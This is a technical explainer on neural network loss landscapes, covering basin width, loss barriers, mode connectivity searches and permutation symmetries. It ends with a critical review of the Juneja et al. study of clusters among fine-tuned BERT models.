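The exponent makes this hard to estimate. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction that extends twice as far as another contributes about 10³⁰¹ times as much volume. A few very long directions therefore contribute nearly all the volume. Random sampling almost always misses them, so the estimate comes out far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often in directions that seem flat from the optimiser's records, then correcting for the uneven sampling. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random starting weights would already behave like the trained model. They don't know how close their estimates are to the true values, so comparisons between models are more useful than the numbers themselves.

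Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers, one trained normally and one "poisoned", meaning trained to fit the training images but fail on a separate set. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller neighbourhood, the region around its weights where its output probabilities stay nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose also found that the neighbourhood of Pythia 31M shrank during training. Chen and colleagues found instead that the region of tolerable noise around their 127-million-weight model widened during training. These results are compatible because Chen and colleagues require only that the model's performance holds up, not that its output probabilities stay nearly the same. A claim about a basin's width therefore means little unless it specifies what has to stay constant.

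Neither kind of width shows whether a second model lies in the same basin. For the ring-shaped loss from earlier, (u² + v² − 1)², with a loss tolerance of 0.1, the straight-line neighbourhood of the model at (1, 0) extends about 68 degrees around the ring in each direction. A model at 120 degrees is outside that neighbourhood, even though the circle connects the two models at zero loss.

Experiments also show that how flat the loss is around a model does not determine whether a low-loss path connects it to another model. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks while varying their size, their data and the noise in training. The main experiment used ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each combination of network width and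 batch size, they measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained models and whether a path of low loss connects separate runs. They found both flat and sharp regions, with and without such paths between runs. Some settings gave nearly the same curvature but differed in whether the runs were connected, so measuring curvature around each model would not have distinguished them. Among these settings, those with connected runs had better test accuracy.

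### The straight line between two models

The definition of the barrier b(w₁, w₂) uses every point on the line between two models and every example in the dataset. In practice, researchers evaluate the loss at a grid of values α₀ = 0, α₁, …, α_m = 1, on some sample D of the data. Writing w(α) for (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂, the number they report is

b̂ = max over k of [ L_D(w(α_k)) − (1 − α_k) · L_D(w₁) − α_k · L_D(w₂) ].

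A coarse grid can only underestimate the barrier, because it may miss the top of the hill. On the double well, where the true barrier is 1, a grid of four evenly spaced points, including the ends, gives 0.79. The 30 points that Frankle and colleagues use give 0.998, so 30 points are plenty for a smooth, wide hill.

A small sample of data adds random error. If the rise in loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, then 100 examples leave an error of about 0.1 and 10,000 leave about 0.01. A measured barrier of 0.05 is about half the error with 100 examples, but five times the error with 10,000. The error also tends to push the estimate up, since b̂ is the largest of several noisy values. Using the same examples at every grid point cancels much of the error.

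The choice of data matters even more than the amount. For example, the model f_w(x) = w²x + w(1 − x) can be compared at w = −1 and w = +1. On a single training example, input 1 with right answer 1, the barrier between them is 1. If a second example is added, input 0 with right answer 1, the average loss is 2 at −1, 1 at the midpoint and 0 at +1. It never rises above the straight line between its end values, so the barrier is 0. The models haven't changed, but the barrier has disappeared because the model at −1 does badly on the new example and is no longer at a minimum of the loss. A barrier is therefore hard to interpret without the losses at the two ends, and a barrier on test data may differ from one on training data.

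For networks that start from different random weights, the loss usually rises and then falls along the straight line between their trained weights. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports that the weight vectors of two such networks are almost perpendicular, and cites earlier work that found high loss in the middle of the line. One reason may be that the averaged network has much smaller weights than any network that training produced, since the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only about 0.71 times as long as each vector.

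The result is often different for related models. Copies that branch off from a partly trained network often have no barrier between them. Renumbering the hidden units of one network can also lower the barrier between it and another. For fine-tuned BERT language models, barriers can serve as distances for clustering. But each measurement covers only the straight line between two models, and a curved path may avoid the barrier, as it does on the ring.

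### Searching for a curved path

In 2018 two groups showed how to search for such a detour in real networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fit a simple curve between the two models. One choice is a Bézier curve with a single adjustable point θ:

γ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

The curve runs from w₁ to w₂, bending towards θ. The search trains θ to lower the average loss along the curve. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) uses AutoNEB, which starts with the straight line, inserts intermediate models along it and trains each one to a lower loss, so that the line gradually bends around the hill. A year later, Fort and colleagues summarized these results: low-loss paths connect every pair of solutions anyone had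 tested.

Yang and colleagues used Bézier curves with one adjustable point to decide which of their networks were connected. They call two models poorly connected when the fitted curve passes through high loss, but this shows only that the search found no low-loss curve of this simple shape. On the ring, the best symmetric curve of this kind from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) peaks at a loss of about 0.04, even though the circle connects the same points at zero loss.

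*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) found the 2018 methods less reliable than their reputation suggests. In four runs of AutoNEB in its standard configuration, on pairs of ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65. A well-trained network has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one about 2.3, so none of these paths has low loss throughout. The original AutoNEB paper reported a peak of 0.0324, but also said that the method does not succeed every time.

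The difficulty with Garipov and colleagues' method was the choice of endpoints. Their released training script uses the same random seed unless the user changes it, so two runs of the example command start from identical weights. When Tian and colleagues tried this, the two trained networks had cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98, depending on the layer, while two networks with different seeds had similarities near 0. The script accepts other seeds, so this doesn't settle which ones the 2018 experiments used. But when Tian and colleagues applied the method to two networks with different seeds, the loss on the path exceeded 1.15.

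### Moving one layer at a time

Tian and colleagues built their own method on the observation that two networks with a barrier between them may have none if one interpolates a single layer and leaves the others alone. Their algorithm starts at one model and repeats four steps:

1. Move some of the layers a small part of the way towards the other model, typically 0.1% of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale those layers so that their weights regain their original spread, since averaging unrelated weights shrinks them.
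3. Train on small batches until the loss falls below a threshold, such as 0.04.
4. Rescale again and save the result as the next point on the path.

The algorithm begins by moving a few layers and adds more in stages, usually in the order that data passes through them. Moving every layer at once works for LeNet on handwritten digits but fails for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

Tian and colleagues repeated the search at least ten times for each of three kinds of image classifier, with different pairs of networks, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 every time. With more tuning and computation, they found a path between two ResNet18 networks where the loss never exceeded 0.006. They also connected networks trained with different learning rates and different penalties on large weights. For one architecture, they checked that the saved points form a continuous path by measuring the loss at 50 places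 between each point and the next, and it stayed low there too.

For ResNet18, the search took 21 hours on a fast graphics processor and between 3,584 and 35,840 passes through the training data, compared with 30 passes to train one of the endpoints. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to reach most of the networks on the path, because the algorithm repeatedly pushes them towards a target and then repairs the damage.

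In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches pictures to captions. They changed the order of the layers to suit each design and replaced plain SGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They tested one pair of models of each kind and ran AutoNEB for comparison.

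| Model | Search method | Highest training loss on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Flower generator | AutoNEB | 0.17 |
| Flower generator | Layer by layer | 0.03 |
| NanoCLIP | AutoNEB | 6.69 |
| NanoCLIP | Layer by layer | 0.09 |

For NanoCLIP, the lowest training accuracy on the path was 0.05 with AutoNEB and 0.95 with the layer-by-layer search. Some layers had not quite reached the target when the search stopped. For the flower generator, Yao and colleagues measured a peak loss of 0.038 on the straight line across the remaining gap. This is evidence that a path with loss no higher than about 0.04 connects the two generators.

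*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) uses a simpler search. It adds a penalty β‖w − w₂‖² to the loss, which pulls the first model towards the second, and retrains repeatedly while raising β. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, this method moved from each of four solutions to a fifth with almost no change in error on the way. It needs the same check for gaps between successive points. When the same kind of penalty pulled networks towards zero weights instead, the networks jumped from one region to another at five values of β.

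### What a path proves

The logic becomes clearer with one more definition. Let c*(w₁, w₂) be the lowest level at which two models are connected:

c*(w₁, w₂) = min over all paths from w₁ to w₂ of (the highest loss on the path).

In real terrain, this would be the height of the lowest pass between two valleys. It is 1 for the two minima of the double well, where there is only one way across, and 0 for any two points on the ring.

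Every path a researcher finds puts an upper limit on c*. The straight line gives a first limit, and a better search can only lower it. For the NanoCLIP pair, AutoNEB gave a limit of 6.69, and the layer-by-layer search then gave 0.09. The AutoNEB limit was more than 70 times higher, so taking it as proof of separate basins would have been a mistake. Even a small change to the search can make it miss a path. When Yao and colleagues changed only the optimizer, from Adam to SGD, the training loss for NanoCLIP rose by up to two orders of magnitude.

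Failed searches for a low-loss path between two models, however many, don't give a lower limit on the loss that any path between them must reach. Proving that the models are separate at level c requires showing that a wall of loss above c surrounds one and leaves the other outside. The wall can be a single point if there is only one weight, but with d weights it needs d − 1 dimensions and can't have gaps, so measuring the loss at any feasible number of points can't show that it exists. That would take a mathematical proof, and nobody has a general proof for networks of realistic size, either that models are separate or that they are connected. Tian and colleagues suggest that all the networks SGD finds for a given problem may lie in one connected region of low loss, but they note that existing theory covers only simple architectures under strong assumptions.

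Confirming that models share a low-loss component also takes fewer tests than confirming that they form a linear basin. If one path joins models A and B below level c and another joins B and C, the two paths together join A and C. So 99 paths that link all the models are enough to show that 100 models share a component. Showing that they form a linear basin requires testing all 4,950 pairs, because A and C may not be linearly connected even when both are linearly connected to B.

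Even if we were certain that a low-loss path connects two models, we would learn little about whether they belong to the same cluster. Fort and colleagues point to evidence that the networks along such a path compute quite different functions. They also used t-SNE to plot the predictions of three networks throughout training. Each run formed its own group, and models sampled near the end of one run stayed in that run's group. The gaps in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, but they also measured disagreement between the models' predictions directly and found much less within a run than between runs. Models can therefore form separate clusters in function space and still belong to one low-loss component.

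A path also shows a low-loss connection only for the loss that the search kept low. Yao and colleagues connected two flower generators by a path on which the training loss was at most 0.03, but the test loss rose as high as 0.15 before falling back to about 0.04. They also generated 1,000 pictures from each of 41 models along the path, and the models in the middle generally made worse pictures than the two at the ends.

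Nor does a low path show that two models share a basin of attraction. Tilt the ring slightly by adding a small term:

L(u, v) = (u² + v² − 1)² + 0.01v².

There are now two minima, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a path around the ring joins them without the loss rising above 0.01. Most researchers would call these minima connected. Yet gradient flow, which only goes downhill, carries every start with u > 0 to (1, 0) and every start with u < 0 to (−1, 0), so it never crosses the low barrier between them.

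Noise can carry training over a loss barrier, but the height of the lowest barrier may be a poor guide to how long that takes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies runs that get stuck in a local minimum before they reach a better one. The barrier on the lowest path out is only about 0.003. The paper also reports how long SGD took to escape at different learning rates. The logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as expected if random noise had to push the run over a barrier. But the barrier height implied by those times was far greater than 0.003.

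## Symmetries that make one solution look like many

Straight-line distances and barriers depend on matching two models' weights by position, the first weight of one with the first weight of the other, and so on. But the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so the same position can hold weights that do different jobs in the two models. Two models can therefore be far apart, with a high barrier between them, and still compute exactly the same function.

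### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x) + a₂ tanh(w₂x),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. Let the first neuron have weights (w, a) = (2, 1) and the second (0, −1). The second neuron contributes nothing, because tanh(0) = 0, so f(x) = tanh(2x). Swapping the neurons only changes the order of the sum, so the function stays the same. But the list (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) changes from (2, 1, 0, −1) to (0, −1, 2, 1), which is a distance of 4 away.

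Halfway along the straight line between the two lists, both neurons have weights (1, 0). Their output weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the only training example has input 1 and target tanh(2), the squared error is 0 at both ends and about 0.93 at the midpoint, so there is a loss barrier of about 0.93 on the line between the model and a relabelled copy of it.

If half the runs of an experiment ended near the first list and half near the second, clustering by weights, using either distances or angles, would find two tight groups, but clustering by outputs would find one.

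A curved path avoids this barrier. It has five straight pieces, and the function stays tanh(2x) throughout:

1. Raise a₂ from −1 to 0. This changes nothing, because w₂ is 0.
2. Raise w₂ from 0 to 2. This changes nothing, because a₂ is now 0.
3. Lower a₁ from 1 to 0 while raising a₂ from 0 to 1. Both neurons now compute tanh(2x), and their output weights still add up to 1.
4. Lower w₁ from 2 to 0.
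5. Lower a₁ from 0 to −1.

The two copies are therefore in one low-loss component but in different linear basins, like opposite points on the ring. The path exists because the network has a redundant neuron. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, proves that in tanh networks with one hidden layer and a redundant neuron, such paths join all the weight settings that compute the same function. If the second neuron were (1, −1) instead, neither neuron would be redundant, and the function would be computed by exactly eight settings, all isolated points. There are eight because the neurons can be in two orders and each has two choices of sign, since flipping the signs of both w and a leaves a · tanh(wx) unchanged. For deeper networks with no redundant neurons, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss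 Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, show that adding one neuron to each hidden layer is enough to join all the reordered copies of a zero-loss solution.

### Many copies, and stretched ones

A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a common image classifier. With so many possible orders, two independent runs will almost never end with the same one. In large networks, this symmetry therefore scatters unrelated models instead of collecting them into a few groups. Models that descend from one checkpoint inherit its order, which is one reason they stand out as a cluster.

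Some symmetries are continuous. If a network's output depends on two weights only through their product, (1, 4) and (4, 1) are equivalent, and so is every pair on the curve between them where the product is 4. The straight line between them leaves that curve, since its midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), has product 6.25.

Continuous symmetries also affect how wide a basin appears when width is measured by adding noise to the weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, but adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the product by 0.1 in the first case and by 1 in the second. For this reason, Dong and Cheng (2026) argue in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* that researchers should treat all equivalent weight settings as one point and measure curvature there.

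### Aligning two models

Alignment removes the effect of the order before the barrier is measured. It has three steps:

1. Match each neuron of model B to the most similar neuron of model A, using each neuron once.
2. Reorder B's neurons accordingly. This permutes the weights into each layer and the weights out of it, so B computes the same function as before.
3. Interpolate between A and the reordered B, and measure the barrier again.

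In the two-neuron example, step 1 pairs (2, 1) with (2, 1) and (0, −1) with (0, −1). The reordered B is identical to A, so the barrier falls from 0.93 to 0.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that solutions found by SGD will probably have no loss barrier between them once their hidden units are suitably reordered. The formal version of the conjecture applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

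Ainsworth and colleagues then made alignment practical. Their activation matching method pairs neurons that respond alike to the same data. Weight matching uses no data and reorders B's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to A's. For a single layer, standard algorithms find the best matching quickly. With several layers the choices interact, because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights into the next. The joint problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Weight matching therefore improves the ordering one layer at a time until no layer changes, which takes seconds to minutes. A third, much slower method searches for the reordering that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the two networks.

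On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier at the standard width but none once the network was wide enough. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the barrier fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two solutions, not found by SGD, that no reordering can connect. Successful alignment is therefore evidence about the solutions that training reaches, not only about the architecture.

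### Transformers

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have other symmetries besides reordering neurons. Every layer reads from and adds to a shared vector for each token, called the residual stream. Rotating this vector and undoing the rotation in every matrix that reads it leaves the output unchanged. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, can also swap places. Inside each head, certain pairs of matrices affect the output only through their product, so different pairs can give the same output, as in the example with (1, 4) and (4, 1).

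In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues sort these symmetries into four classes. Their best method starts from weight matching, then trains the reorderings and the rotation to lower the loss near the middle of the line between two models. They tested it on small Vision Transformers, which classify images, and small GPT-2 language models, all trained independently.

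Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned much larger published models, including pairs from the Pythia and OLMo families of language models. They also used the symmetries inside each head and transformed both models instead of only one.

| Models | Data for the barrier | Before alignment | After weight matching | After learned alignment |
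|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Vision Transformers | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small Vision Transformers | CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large Vision Transformers | ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | WikiText | 3.74 | not reported | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | WikiText | 8.10 | not reported | 1.53 |

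The first three rows come from Theus and colleagues, and the rest from Li and Shen. The rotation matters, because when Theus and colleagues allowed only reorderings of the residual stream, learned alignment left barriers of 0.45, 0.53 and 1.58 in their three tests.

The Pythia result is weaker than it looks from the 0.18 barrier alone. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on the same dataset. The alignment changes the models between the two end models, but not what the end models compute. For the 6.9-billion-parameter pair, perplexity (e to the power of the loss) is about 13 at both ends, drops to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and climbs to 15.7 in the middle. The loss in the middle is 0.18 above the ends, but about 0.48 above the dips near them. A barrier therefore remains after alignment, though it is far lower than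 before.

Interpolation preserves other abilities less well. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 83.9%, while the interpolated model scores 35.5% without alignment and 64.4% with it.

### Separate before or after alignment

Two models can lie in separate basins before alignment and in the same basin after it, so anyone claiming that they are separate should state which case they mean. In the double well, flipping the sign of w leaves the function unchanged, so alignment removes the barrier between w = −1 and w = +1, but gradient flow still never crosses from one side to the other.

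The same holds for reordered networks. Let P be a reordering of the neurons. Since L(Pw) = L(w) for every w, the gradients satisfy ∇L(Pw) = P∇L(w), and therefore

Pw − η∇L(Pw) = P(w − η∇L(w)).

If training starts from the reordered weights and uses the same data order, each step gives a reordered version of the original result, so the whole run is a reordered copy of the original run. Each copy of an isolated solution therefore has its own basin of attraction, and these basins all have the same shape. They count as one basin only if the final set A is defined to include all the copies.

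Alignment can change the number of low-loss components. For linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering neurons can connect zero-loss solutions that previously had no zero-loss path between them. The proof covers networks with square, invertible weight matrices and at least two neurons per layer.

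Aligning models in pairs isn't enough to show that more than two share a linear basin, because each model must keep one fixed neuron order. The order that best aligns B with A may differ from the one that best aligns B with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier evidence supported only the pairwise claim. It gives early evidence that one order per model can work for a whole group, since barriers among three networks, each in a single order, fell as the networks became wider.

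Failure to find an alignment is weak evidence that none exists. Ainsworth and colleagues say that networks of realistic width have so many possible reorderings that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove. In the table, weight matching left the barrier between the large Vision Transformers almost unchanged, but a better search removed about 90% of it. Anyone who had tried only weight matching would have concluded that the models were separate even after alignment.

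Li and Shen also prove that any alignment possible by transforming both models is possible by transforming only one. On a medium-sized Vision Transformer, their search reached a barrier of 0.82 when transforming both models and 1.05 when transforming one, a difference that comes entirely from how well the search went.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, report failures on a larger scale. They re-initialised trained transformers, retrained them from different seeds, and aligned the results by their weights. When they re-initialised the whole network, they found straight lines without a loss barrier between the aligned networks on small datasets, but not on ImageNet or WikiText-103. They don't conclude that no such lines exist there, because nobody has a complete list of a deep network's symmetries or a general way to certify that an alignment is the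 best one.

A barrier that remains after alignment may also come from averaging. *REPAIR* (2022) found that in averaged networks, neurons' signals vary less between inputs as depth increases, until they are nearly constant.

### When the order hardly matters

Labelling is a much smaller problem for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. They start with their neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights too little to change which neurons match. If fine-tuning moved each of the four weights in the two-neuron example by 0.1, the list would move by 0.2, while swapping the two neurons would move it by 4.

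Experiments suggest that the matching also stays stable during ordinary training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity* found that a single reordering can align two networks at every step of training. This fits the finding, also noted by Entezari and colleagues, that copies branching off from a partly trained network often have no barrier between them.

Newly initialised parts are an exception. If each fine-tuned model gets its own classification head with a hidden layer, the neurons in that layer have no common order. Aligning only these parts is easier than aligning a whole network. When Tran and colleagues re-initialised only the first attention layer and froze the rest, alignment reliably gave low-barrier linear paths between models, even on ImageNet and WikiText-103.

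A loss barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint is therefore harder to explain by differences in neuron order. Juneja and colleagues found such barriers in 2022. Running weight matching on the two models tests this explanation and takes little compute. If it leaves the neurons in their original order, a different order is unlikely to be the cause.

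## The fine-tuned BERT experiment: two clusters, tested as basins

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for clusters, loss barriers and movement during training in the same set of models. The models were fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights that Google released in 2018. All the copies for a given task had the same architecture, pre-trained weights and training data, so they shared a loss surface. Differences in pre-trained weights or training data therefore can't explain why they split into groups.

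Juneja and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. BERT is very small by current standards, but the paper remains a standard counterexample to the view that copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up linearly connected. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that image classifiers fine-tuned this way do. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, for example, cites the BERT result as evidence that linear connectivity can fail outside computer vision.

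### The models and the tests

The experiment used three tasks. In MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. In CoLA, it decides whether an English sentence is acceptable. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not.

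Juneja and colleagues used 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI for an earlier study, and trained 100 more on QQP and 48 on CoLA. For MNLI and QQP, a single seed set both the order of the training data and the starting weights of the classification head, while for CoLA only the order varied. Juneja and colleagues also used a different training script for CoLA, chosen because it gave more pronounced barriers, so the CoLA runs can't show how common barriers are in general.

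Models with nearly the same score on ordinary test data can still rely on different rules, so each task also needed a test on which shortcuts fail. For MNLI this was HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch three shortcuts. The most important is lexical overlap, answering "yes" whenever the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. This fails because "the dog chased the cat" contains every word of "the cat chased the dog" but doesn't imply it. For QQP the test was PAWS-QQP, which rearranges the words of questions so that the meaning may change. For CoLA it was a set of sentences from linguistics papers not used in the training data.

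### The convexity gap

For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues interpolated from α = 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss of all 11 resulting models on the same 512 random examples. They then needed a distance that would be small inside a basin and large between basins.

They define an ε-convex basin as a convex set S of weights in which averaging never costs more than ε. That is, for any points w₁, …, w_k in S, and any non-negative α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1,

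L(Σ αᵢwᵢ) ≤ ε + Σ αᵢL(wᵢ).

Unlike Neyshabur and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require the loss to rise outside the set, or the set to contain a minimum. In the double well, the hillside from w = 1.5 to w = 2 is an ε-convex basin even for ε = 0, because the loss curves upwards all along it.

The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models:

CG(w₁, w₂) = max over β and γ of b((1 − β)w₁ + βw₂, (1 − γ)w₁ + γw₂),

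where β and γ run from 0 to 1 and b is the barrier defined earlier. It can find a hill that the ordinary barrier misses. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. It never rises above the value at the ends, so the barrier is 0. But between the two dips it climbs from 0.2 to 0.4 and back, so the convexity gap is 0.2. Such dips are common, because averaging two fine-tuned models often gives a better one.

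Juneja and colleagues prove that every pair of models in an ε-convex basin has a convexity gap of at most ε. The converse doesn't hold, because the loss can be low along all three sides of a triangle and high in the middle. When they plotted the loss on planes through three MNLI models, they found a small rise in the centre even when all three were of the same kind.

They then ran spectral clustering, the method Gueta and colleagues used, with the convexity gap as the distance. The method places models with small gaps between them close together in a new space, then finds two cluster centres there. The difference between a model's distances to the two centres measures how firmly it belongs to its cluster. No model changed clusters when they halved the sample to 256 examples. On that smaller sample, the correlation between this difference and accuracy on the lexical-overlap test was −0.65.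 The correlation was weaker, at −0.49, when they used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap and the full sample.

### What the two clusters had learned

On MNLI, the smaller cluster had 12 of the 100 models. The table gives each cluster's average score and the standard deviation across its models. F1 and the Matthews correlation are both 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Training task | Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
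|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI validation data | Accuracy | 0.844 ± 0.002 | 0.839 ± 0.002 |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 ± 0.110 | 0.096 ± 0.033 |
| QQP | QQP validation data | F1 | 0.879 ± 0.001 | 0.872 ± 0.002 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 ± 0.005 | 0.424 ± 0.004 |
| CoLA | Sentences from the same papers | Matthews correlation | 0.601 ± 0.017 | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA | Sentences from other papers | Matthews correlation | 0.537 ± 0.015 | 0.576 (one model) |

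The two MNLI clusters differ by half a percentage point on ordinary data and by about 20 points on the lexical-overlap test. The right answer to every question in that test is "no", so guessing yes or no at random would score 50%. The larger cluster, which Juneja and colleagues call the generalizing one, averages only 30%. The best model in the smaller cluster scores about 16%. If scores in the larger cluster follow a rough bell curve, about a tenth of its models score no higher than that, so the two clusters' scores overlap.

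Juneja and colleagues describe the larger cluster as aware of syntax and the smaller one as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Part of their evidence is a second HANS test, which a model fails if it assumes that every grammatical unit of a true sentence is also true. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains the clause "the dog barked" but doesn't imply it. Models that did well on this test tended to be in the smaller cluster. Their explanation is that a model can't misuse grammatical units it hasn't learned to recognise. This is plausible but incomplete, because all the words of "the dog barked" appear in the longer sentence, so a model that relied purely on word overlap would fail too.

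On QQP the link between clusters and strategies is weaker. The clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP, and Juneja and colleagues report that ordinary validation scores track the convexity gap better than PAWS-QQP scores do. The smaller cluster may simply contain slightly worse models. (Since they measured the gap and the ordinary scores on the same validation set, that comparison isn't clean either.)

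On CoLA, a single model out of 48 accounts for every substantial convexity gap. It scores 2.6 standard deviations better than the rest on sentences from other papers. One model can show that a barrier is possible when only the data order varies, but not that repeated runs end up in the same region, or what models in that region have in common.

Plots of the barriers show the split most directly. For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst models on the lexical-overlap test. Models within each group were well connected to one another, but the loss rose along the lines between models from different groups. Picking the extremes makes the contrast look sharper than it would for typical models.

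They also tested other explanations. Sharpness predicted the models' behaviour poorly, which counts against the idea that the worse models merely sat in sharper minima. If the models' neurons were in different orders, realigning them should lower the barriers. But the alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues, applied within each attention head, left the order unchanged, as expected for models from one checkpoint.

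The third concern is that the main clusters come from validation loss, whereas training minimizes training loss, and the two can have different barriers. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports pairs of small networks with no barrier on test data but a clear one on training data. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI clustering with training loss and again found a strong relation to the lexical-overlap scores, so the MNLI barriers are also present in the training loss.

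### Do the clusters trap training?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether the models in the smaller cluster just needed more training time. They computed the convexity gaps between all 100 QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked how each model moved relative to the two centres. Models near the boundary of the smaller cluster tended to drift towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. The researchers conclude that the clusters are distinct local minima that can trap training, and that one can predict early on which strategy a run will end with.

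The inward movement is evidence against the idea that all the models were slowly converging on one place, but it doesn't show that they are trapped in their groups. On the ring-shaped loss from earlier, (u² + v² − 1)², runs started near 0 degrees and near 120 degrees also form two groups that tighten during training, with a barrier of about 0.56 on the straight line between them. Yet nothing holds a model in its group, because a model pushed along the circle stays where the push leaves it.

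The training schedule may add to the effect. By default, Google's BERT script lowers the learning rate steadily towards zero, so every run moves more slowly and with less noise near the end, whether or not higher loss surrounds it.

Some models crossed from the smaller cluster to the larger one during training. Because the seed fixes the order of the remaining data, these models were already in the larger cluster's basin of attraction when they were still in the smaller cluster by convexity gap. So the boundary between the clusters halfway through training was not the boundary between basins of attraction.

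The public record also starts late in training. One QQP run, Hugging Face's *bert_ft_qqp-14* (2022), includes weights from steps 15,000, 20,000, 25,000, 30,000 and 34,110, the last step. Another, Hugging Face's *bert_ft_qqp-1*, has PAWS-QQP results from steps 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110, which are probably the three stages in the paper. If so, the first comparison comes 44% of the way through training. Comparisons from that point on can show whether clusters persist, but not how they formed, and a prediction made then is not very early.

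Three snapshots may also miss changes between them. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes models that could learn either of two grammatical rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, and reports their accuracy on unfamiliar sentences every 2,000 steps. Some seeds settled on one rule, while others swung between the two even though their accuracy on familiar data stayed steady. A few widely spaced checkpoints could make an unstable run look settled.

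### Evidence against two separate basins

The appendices of the BERT paper contain most of the evidence against its strongest claim. First, a curved path of nearly constant loss joins a model from one MNLI group to a model from the other. Juneja and colleagues used Garipov and colleagues' methods to find it, and they describe such paths as easy to find; the search they plot took about 720 training steps. The two models are therefore in the same low-loss component, at a level close to their own loss. Performance on the lexical-overlap test gets worse along the path, so models that behave quite differently can share a component.

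Membership is also a matter of degree, since models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave slightly more like those in the smaller one. A continuum with two dense regions would produce this gradient, but two sharply separated basins might not.

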